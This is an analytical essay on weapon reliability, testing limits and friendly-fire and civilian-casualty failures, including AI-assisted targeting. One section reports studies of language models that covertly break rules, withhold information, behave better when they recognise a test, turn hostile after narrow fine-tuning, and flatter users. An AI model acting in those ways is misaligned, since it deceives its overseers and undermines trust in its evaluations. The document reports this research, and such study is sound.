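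Suppose 300 weapons share a flaw whose trigger occurs on one night in 3,000 and makes them all fail. Over 1,000 days, the expected number of failures is still 100, as in the original example. But there is a 72% chance that the trigger never occurs in that time, and if it does, all 300 weapons fail before any report reaches an engineer. A fix can only help if the trigger occurs again on a later night. With the same effectiveness of 0.8, even an instant fix prevents at most about 12 of the 100 expected failures, compared with 74 when the failures occur separately.

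Scharre argues that people are less likely to fail in this way, because thousands of them will not make exactly the same mistake at the same moment. That is true of most mistakes, but his own account of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns weakens the contrast a little. Army investigators criticised a culture in which crews trusted the system without question, so training can give people a shared flaw too. Software copies are still much more alike than crews. An enemy can exploit that similarity by finding the trigger and choosing when to use it, and the 1 in 3,000 chance then no longer applies.

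Decision-makers can underestimate the harm from a large fleet even when failures are independent. Scharre imagines officials hearing that tests have verified a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide. That sounds safe, but it could mean hundreds of fratricides if friendly aircraft and other forces encounter the weapon millions of times. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, thought that many encounters were possible for Patriot in Iraq.

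### What can testing show?

Testers can try to find a flaw before crews do, but a series of tests without failures doesn't rule one out. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if testers see no failures in n trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and advised using it for more than 30 patients.

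Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that p is below 1 in 10,000, which is more missiles than anyone could fire to test one design. To show that p is below 1 in 10,000,000, they need about 30 million trials, as many exposures as the whole fleet in the example would have in 82 years.

The bound is also a poor value to put into the harm model. Suppose an old air-defence system misidentifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000, and a new one has made no mistakes in 1,000 trials. The rule gives the new system an upper bound of 3 in 1,000. An analyst who used that bound as p would conclude that the new system is three times worse, although its clean record is evidence that it is better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the chance of events that have not yet happened, warns that such caution can lead to poor decisions later. It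 recommends using all the available information and carrying the full uncertainty through the calculation.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking what somebody should expect after a period of perfect operation. If that person has no other information, the chance that software which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without strong prior reasons to trust the software, 1,000 hours without a failure give an even chance that the next 1,000 hours will also pass without one, and only a 10% chance that the next 9,000 will. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, testers would first have to observe a billion hours without one.

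Civil aviation has a similar standard, which allows critical equipment at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 airliners that only just met this standard would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to show that a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate.

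Faster computers have since made it practical to simulate enormous numbers of trials, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The results then depend on whether the simulation is accurate, including whether it correctly identifies wrong answers. They also pointed out that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, although others often credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence science laboratory, likewise argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

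Hegseth's case for learning in the field is strongest for flaws that testing is likely to miss but service is likely to reveal, as long as the force can bear the first few failures. Suppose testers run 10,000 trials and the weapon then has a million exposures in service. A flaw that appears once in 100,000 exposures has a 90% chance of getting through testing unseen, but will cause about ten failures in service. Much more common flaws will usually show up in the tests, and much rarer ones probably will not appear in testing or service.

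### How quickly does fixing improve a weapon?

Engineers have tried since the 1960s to predict how reliability improves as testers find faults and remove them. In 1964 a researcher named Duane studied development tests of aircraft accessories and found a regular pattern. If C is the total number of failures so far divided by the total test time t, then roughly:

C = k × t^(−α)

This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the growth rate, α, is how steeply it falls. The historical average for α in the Pentagon handbook is 0.34 for systems that run continuously. At that rate, ten times as much testing cuts the cumulative failure rate by a little more than half. Cutting it to a tenth would take nearly 900 times as much testing, if the pattern held for that long.

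Duane's line doesn't account for chance, so in the 1970s Crow turned it into a statistical model, now called Crow-AMSAA after the Army analysis office that popularised it. In the model, failures occur at random, at an average rate of μβt^(β−1), where t is testing time and μ sets the scale. The rate falls as testing goes on if β is below 1, stays the same if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1.

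Both versions work only if the future resembles the past. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report by an expert panel on American defence systems, explains that such models generally assume nothing changes between tests except the fixes. If testers find and fix faults in the cold and then move to the heat, the weapon may appear to get worse even though it has fewer faults. War changes conditions far more than that. The panel does not support using these models for forecasts without thorough validation, which it expects would regularly show that they cannot predict reliability beyond the very near future.

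The Pentagon also uses a different kind of model, which follows each type of fault separately. It assumes that every type causes failures independently, at its own steady rate, until a fix reduces that rate by a known share. In the language of the previous section, every fault must be repeatable. Managers also decide which faults to leave alone, for example because a commercial supplier made the part. These choices set a ceiling on reliability:

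best possible time between failures = initial time between failures / (1 − s × e)

Here s is the share of the initial failure rate that comes from faults the programme is willing to fix. If s is 0.95 and e is the historical average of 0.70, the ceiling is about three times the initial figure. If a programme fields a weapon that is ten times less reliable than it should be, ordinary fixes therefore cannot close the gap, and the weapon would need a redesign. This ceiling matters because, as the National Research Council found, perceived urgency often leads the Pentagon to field systems that have not demonstrated adequate reliability.

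Longer testing also brings diminishing returns in practice. Littlewood and Strigini analysed tests of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers had found the faults that often caused failures early on, and those that remained rarely caused one. In some large systems, about a third of all faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

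Butler and Finelli estimated how much testing very high reliability would require. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

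### When a fix adds a fault

Most growth models assume that fixes work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can also introduce a new fault, which could make the software worse by any amount. A fix that makes the software worse has a negative e in the harm model. Removing a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years gains almost nothing, so even a small chance of adding a serious fault can make the fix a bad idea. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time and see no failure arise from the fix.

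This is a bigger problem for learned models, such as a neural network that labels radar tracks. In ordinary code, an engineer who changes a rule can usually find the other parts of the program that depend on it. A neural network has no separate rule for each kind of aircraft. Developers retrain it on new examples, which adjusts many of its internal numbers at once, and they cannot tell what else has changed just by looking at those numbers. Scharre describes a 2015 study in which image classifiers were more than 99.6% confident that pictures resembling static or wavy lines showed animals or other objects. People would not have predicted these mistakes, so they would not have thought to test for them.

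Experiments with language models show that retraining can remove most of a fault. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, a fix effectiveness of about 0.97. But the retrained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert actions, so the fix may be less effective in real use. A military force could face a similar problem if a targeting model learned the peculiarities of the test range.

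Retraining a model on a narrow task can also unintentionally change its behaviour elsewhere. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, which the original model did not do. The researchers were not trying to fix anything, so the experiment does not measure how often repairs go wrong.

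In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, partly to make better use of feedback from users, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts and anger. The company's standard tests had looked good, but it had no specific test for flattery before release. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, but it had already reached a very large number of people. A military force that keeps the previous version of its model can also reverse a faulty update, provided it notices the fault and its weapons can still receive the old software.

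None of these results gives a value of e for a targeting model, which does a narrower job than a chatbot and might be easier to test. A retrained model may score 0.97 on the fault its developers were fixing and still be worse at something else. To show that an update has not added a fault that appears more than once in 10,000 exposures, testers need about 30,000 new trials without a failure. Hegseth allows 30 days for putting a new model into use, so they would have to run 1,000 trials a day. A computer can quickly run a classifier on that many recorded radar tracks, but somebody first has to collect tracks that resemble those of the next war.

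## What did friendly-fire shootdowns teach, and what did the lessons change?

A friendly-fire shootdown should be one of the easier fatal failures to learn from, because the jet's base expects it back and its absence is hard to overlook. Ground forces, by contrast, have often overlooked their own fratricides. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a 1993 study for the US Congress, found that estimates of past rates had been unrealistically low. More cases came to light after the 1991 Gulf War partly because American tank shells left traces of uranium on whatever they hit. In 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft within 11 days, so the second loss is a test of how much the Army could learn from the first in that time.

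### The Tornado and the F-16

Patriot is a ground-based system of radars, computers and missile launchers. During the invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the rear aircraft began its descent, the screen at a nearby Patriot battery showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's IFF equipment queried the aircraft and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

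The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how this happened. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover models from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had probably lost power. The cockpit may not have shown that kind of fault, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedures for a failed IFF.

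The battery had few other ways to check. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. As McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, the crew therefore depended on the encrypted mode alone for identification, and that mode failed.

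The crew also had reasons to trust what the screen showed. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and rely on the system, and had taught them little about false alarms. According to FlightGlobal (2004), they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

The ministry says the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the 1970s, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, perhaps counting from a later moment. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)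 reports that the command's investigators found no negligence.

About two days later (accounts differ by a day), a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 near Najaf. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a HARM missile, which wrecked the radar but hurt nobody. The Air Force called this an accident. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes another F-16 pilot, who complained that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis" and noted that they now had one fewer radar.

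Pilots had noticed the problem. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot, named American Patriot missiles among his top concerns in his last e-mail home. On 2 April a Patriot shot down his aircraft near Karbala and killed him.

### The quick fix that failed

By then, commanders had already changed the rules. After the loss of the Tornado, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). The computer could still classify tracks automatically, but the battery could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted people to take a second look before each shot.

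White died while this rule was in force. A battery reported his F/A-18 to its headquarters as an Iraqi missile, and the headquarters labelled the track a missile too. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile, and its crew concluded that they were the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false ballistic-missile track. If the same interference affected both radars, their agreement was much weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed.

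According to Central Command, the headquarters then ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F/A-18.

The standby rule reached the batteries within days, about as fast as any fix can. It required somebody to act before a battery could fire, but readying a launcher now amounted to deciding to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

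From the Tornado shootdown, the Army could have drawn the narrow lesson that it needed tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles and a better cockpit warning. Those changes would have protected the next Tornado but not White, whose aircraft the computer labelled a ballistic missile. The broader problem was that crews trusted an automatic label in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Addressing this might have saved White, but no army could retrain its crews in 11 days. The ministry did not publish its findings until May 2004, long after the fighting they might have influenced.

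After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each shot. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft during the war. But a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain permission, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of the fight. The most effective wartime correction therefore gave up most of what the weapon was for, though luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

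### How often was Patriot wrong?

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon. It counted 41,000 coalition flights, about 60 Patriot fire units, and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, of which eight succeeded and the ninth probably did. The two shootdowns killed three aircrew. One error rate depends on the total number of engagements. Nine missiles and two aircraft make 11, which matches Hawley's total. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* also gives nine intercepts, and adds that crews did not fire at six other missiles because of where they were going to land.

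| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shootdowns per friendly flight | 2 ÷ 41,000 | 1 in 20,500, or about 0.005% |
| Share of engagements aimed at friendly aircraft | 2 ÷ 11 | About 18% |

The percentages differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and both are correct. The rate per flight better approximates the risk to a pilot about to take off, though it includes many flights that went nowhere near a battery. A crew about to fire needs the rate per engagement. That rate is very uncertain because there were only 11 engagements, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

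The gap is wide because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile that Patriot engaged. At that ratio, even a very small error rate per flight makes a large share of engagements mistaken. With the same nine missiles, the error rate would have had to be about 1 in 450,000 flights for only one engagement in 100 to be a mistake.

The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage. Raytheon, the manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed. That is compatible with the board's criticism that the design suited a heavy missile attack and was a poor match for this war. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. If so, doing without it would have been worse than accepting both shootdowns,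 but commanders had other options. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, thought that operators could have had more control over each shot without adding much time.

### What changed later, and when

The board recommended more operator control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted repairs to IFF, a better shared picture of the air, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Progress on these was slow:

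| Date | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late March 2003 | Patriot launchers on standby | A battery shot down the F/A-18 anyway |
| April 2003 | Air Force permission required for every shot | No more launches in the war; the Air Force still controlled Patriot's shots in 2017 |
| 2004 to mid-2007 | RAF plan to fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s | The RAF expected to finish the first 40 in 2004 |
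| 2005–06 | Army trial of new Patriot software and a new command post | Fratricides recurred in the test |
| By 2017 | Army training covers situations like those of 2003 | Similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades |

The Army developed the new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, largely to correct the faults of 2003. It was still testing the software in 2006, more than three years after the loss of the Tornado. The tests included a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, which would move the decision to fire from two people in a van at the battery to a larger team with more information.

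Hawley and his colleagues observed the trial and found that fratricides, and conditions that could cause them, were "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the software required more of operators than its training standard provided. But the request to release the software to units hardly addressed these problems.

Instructors began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its labels. Hawley considers the acceptance that it can be wrong perhaps the most important change. But in 2017 he found that training was not much longer than before, and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became really proficient. The old errors were most likely to return when a test departed from its script, and an enemy can also be expected to do things crews haven't rehearsed.

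### Why did nobody fix a known fault?

The encrypted IFF mode that performed so badly in 2003 had already done so in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that this deficiency "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix". The fault remained uncorrected even though it met all three conditions for correction: it was repeatable, observable and, in an exercise, survivable.

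The board gives no explanation, but one likely reason is that a failure in an exercise has few consequences for the people involved, since the aircraft still lands safely. Responsibility is also divided. The air force owns the transponder, the army owns the equipment that queries it, and a headquarters distributes the codes, so each can reasonably regard the fault as somebody else's.

Similarly, Hawley reports that operational tests had shown Patriot's computer mislabeling aircraft. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could. When tests revealed problems with human performance, officials often called them isolated training issues to deal with later, but usually nobody dealt with them. Hawley had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. In 2004 a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted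 everything that happened.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons. If operators can comment only at the final tests, developers hear from them too late to change the basic design, and accidents become more likely. This is a good argument for involving users early and often, as Hegseth wants, but it explains Patriot's troubles in 2003 less well. By then the system had been in service for 19 years, and the Army had done too little with plenty of feedback, including stories of close calls with friendly aircraft during the 1991 war.

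Britain moved faster to fix its part of the problem. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a ground or air controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Tornado was the only aircraft the RAF lost in the war. The deaths may have prompted Britain to act when poor results in exercises had not, though the job was also easier for a smaller force with fewer aircraft to modify.

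### The Gettysburg

The US Army modelled its Fire Coordination Center on the combat information centre of Navy cruisers that carry Aegis, an automated air-defence system. In that room, a team combines data from many sensors. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the team on one of these cruisers, USS Gettysburg, made much the same mistake as the Patriot crews.

The Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, hours after American jets had attacked the Houthis in Yemen. Its crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for Houthi anti-ship missiles and fired a missile at each within about a minute. Both airmen in the leading jet ejected just before the impact and survived. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The crew had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

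The Navy published its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a failure on board to challenge the mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), IFF had also malfunctioned repeatedly for weeks, and the group had done little about it. The data link that should have shown the positions of friendly aircraft had gone down for three hours that evening.

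The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on duty did not know that IFF was not working. Some of the crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, they saw an aircraft that gave no friendly reply and did not know that the missing reply was weak evidence that it was hostile.

Somebody told the ship over the radio to stop shooting, but the officer responsible for passing on such an order gave none for almost five minutes. No engineer could have fixed anything in the minute between the two launches, so the crew of the trailing jet depended on somebody ordering a halt and, in the end, on luck.

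The Gettysburg shootdown also shows a limit to the board's remedy of more operator control. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, contrasts the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. On the Gettysburg, the captain decided to fire, a decision investigators called "neither responsible nor prudent". Human control did not help because the crew had a wrong picture of the aircraft around them. The board had warned of this danger in 2005, naming Aegis and Patriot among the systems that did not share data well enough.

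Correction went better after this shootdown than it had with Patriot. The Navy found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and an officer told The War Zone that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults. It also began 15 training initiatives and relieved the captain. Nobody had died, so this is a fair example of a force learning from a failure that it could bear. But the software fixes were still under way a year later, and the Navy could have started sooner. Sailors had seen the faults for weeks, but their reports did not properly reach their superiors. One commentary, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, claims that a Gettysburg operator correctly identified the jet, but that his message got stuck because of a computer problem known since 2021, which would have given the Navy three years to fix it.

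### Kuwait and Hormuz

US forces have again lost aircraft to friendly fire in the war with Iran. An F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

The largest loss came on the morning of 2 March, local time, when Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) announced that all six aircrew ejected safely. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reported that one of the pilots was flying again within about a month, when he survived a surface-to-air missile hitting his jet over Iran.

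Press reports based on people familiar with the early findings attribute the shootdowns to a Kuwaiti fighter rather than a Patriot battery, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), although the announcement blamed Kuwaiti air defences. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) adds that the fighter reportedly fired three missiles while Iranian drones were crossing into Kuwait, though the outlet could not confirm this. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported in September that the Congressional Research Service counted all three jets as friendly-fire losses. Neither government appears to have published a final inquiry.

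If the reports are right, a single pilot in Kuwait made the same mistake three times in one engagement, and a new version of Patriot's software would have made no difference. This would suggest that people, as well as machines, can repeat an error before anyone can step in.

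## Are civilian deaths noticed well enough to be corrected?

Civilian deaths are harder to notice than lost jets, because an air base knows which jets should return, but an attacking force has no list of the people living around its targets. If a missile hits the wrong house, the drone's camera shows a ruined house, just as it would after a correct strike. Relatives and neighbours know who was inside, but they can rarely contact the headquarters that ordered the strike, and its investigators often cannot reach them.

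The force may even record the mistake as a success. In September 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State bombed two houses near Mosul, in Iraq, and killed four members of the Razzo family. It then posted video of the strike online, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. In *The Uncounted* (2017), the reporters Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal traced what had happened.

### Iran Air Flight 655

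Some civilian deaths are impossible to miss because people outside the military are keeping track, as they do with airliners. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. Controllers at Dubai's tower were soon asking where the aircraft was, according to *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018).

It took longer to establish how the mistake had happened. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its usual air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the Navy's inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

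In his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Crowe wrote that the ship's Aegis system had collected accurate data and that nobody had advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. Identifying the aircraft was the crew's job, and the crew misread two things.

One was the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used, and an operator picked up a military code as well as the airliner's civilian one. His equipment received signals from a set range of distances, which he had to adjust by hand to follow the aircraft. The military code probably came from an F-14 fighter on the ground, but the crew labelled the airliner an F-14.

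The other mistake was about altitude. Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Crowe called this the most puzzling mistake, and the inquiry could not explain it. Cox later attributed it to the Aegis computer, which had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about the old number, he got a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. If Cox is right, the system reused a number while people were still using it to decide whether to fire, so neither "accurate data" nor "human error" describes the fault very well.

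Crowe doubted that either misreading had decided the outcome. The captain of the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats and had less than five minutes to judge an aircraft that was heading for him and ignoring his warnings. But the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft on a less capable radar, saw it climb and concluded that it was an airliner. He said nothing because he assumed that the Vincennes crew had better information. He was under much less pressure, but his correct identification makes it harder to treat the Vincennes crew's errors as unimportant.

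Within seven weeks, Crowe had recommended that the ship's large display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that designers make vital information stand out. By then the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had also announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy disciplined nobody. These changes addressed the altitude error better than the IFF error, and in 2024 the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, fired on friendly jets after the ship's IFF had failed.

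### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a Toyota in Kabul. Operators had followed the car for about eight hours and believed the driver was preparing a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed ten civilians, including Ahmadi and seven children.

US Central Command at first said it had no indication of civilian deaths, and took a second explosion as evidence that the car had carried explosives. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the strike "righteous". On 10 September the New York Times used security-camera footage and interviews to show that Ahmadi had spent the day driving colleagues and loading water containers. A week later the head of Central Command admitted the strike had been a tragic mistake.

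The military had known more than it said. According to documents the Times obtained later, analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike. So analysts noticed the failure, but correction stalled when their reports conflicted with what senior officers already believed. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. His recommendations included assigning someone to challenge the team's judgement before a strike.

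Kabul was an unusually good place for outsiders to find such an error, because reporters could visit the house, the aid organisation had cameras, and the withdrawal had drawn international attention. A family in a village under Islamic State control would have had no visiting reporters, cameras or international attention.

### How many deaths do official counts miss?

Khan and Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq, interviewed survivors and officials, and checked satellite images. For three areas, they gave the coalition the locations and dates of all 103 strikes they had identified. They found that one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, while the coalition's own figures for the whole of Iraq implied one in 157. A Central Command spokesman replied that the coalition was conducting one of the most precise air campaigns in history. Strikes in those three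 areas may have been deadlier than average, but that could hardly explain a 31-fold difference between the two rates.

In 2019 Amnesty International and Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, published a study of the 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria. Their researchers visited more than 200 strike sites and combined their findings with local reports. They counted more than 1,600 civilians killed by the coalition and had verified 641 of those deaths in person, while the coalition had acknowledged 159 civilian deaths. The coalition's spokesman said that any unintended death was tragic but had to be weighed against the risk of letting Islamic State go on killing.

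The gap was much smaller in Yemen in 2025. Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in that spring's air campaign. The Pentagon counted 153, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The Pentagon's total for the year leaves out everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

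These comparisons give rough values for q, the chance that people able to correct a failure recognise it. The last two columns put them into the earlier example of a flaw that causes one failure every ten days:

| Comparison | Official count | Independent count | Implied q | Failures in 1,000 days | Chance that nobody recognises a failure in a 100-day war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes that killed civilians, Iraq | 1 in 157 | 1 in 5 | 0.03 | 50 | 73% |
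| Deaths in Raqqa | 159 | 1,600 | 0.10 | 33 | 37% |
| Deaths in Yemen | 153 | 224 | 0.68 | 26 | 0.1% |

With the Iraqi figure, a 100-day war would probably end before anybody had recognised any of its ten failures, so even an instant fix would be useless.

The true values of q could be higher than these. Some of the dead were near targets that the coalition had identified correctly, so their deaths did not reveal a fault in the system. Independent researchers can also mistake fighters for civilians, and they lack the military's strike logs and video. If Amnesty's 641 verified deaths are the right comparison for Raqqa, q rises to 0.25. The true values could also be lower, because recognising a failure requires tracing the deaths to a cause as well as accepting that civilians died.

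### Minab: the data, the model or the people?

AI can make that tracing harder. When software recommends a target, the error may lie in its data, in how the model processed the data, or in a person's approval. The deadliest known case of the 2026 war with Iran involves all three stages, though investigators have not publicly established how much each contributed.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of at least 123 children killed. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media put the total at 182 dead, including 168 children. President Trump blamed Iran for the strike.

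The best-documented error is in the data. The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) reported that it was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, and that it had since gained public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target in the data it gave Central Command.

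An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on the inquiry. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Maven's maker, Palantir, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

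As with Patriot's faulty IFF, each group could therefore believe that the check was somebody else's job.

CNN's sources described the human part differently, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the platform for developing targets contained alerts. The two accounts may concern different software or different staff, but they call for different fixes. Engineers can add a warning if the staff saw none. But if officials saw warnings and went ahead, another warning will do little, and the software should instead block any target whose intelligence nobody has recently checked.

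No one has established that AI caused the strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But software that recommends a site because of a false label in its inputs may be working correctly. No public evidence shows that the school was among the roughly 1,000 targets that Claude suggested through Maven that day. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but he was not describing the inquiry's findings.

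The known error in the Minab strike was an old label on a real building, which can explain the strike without a misreading by the model. Maven does misread images, though. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put its accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts.

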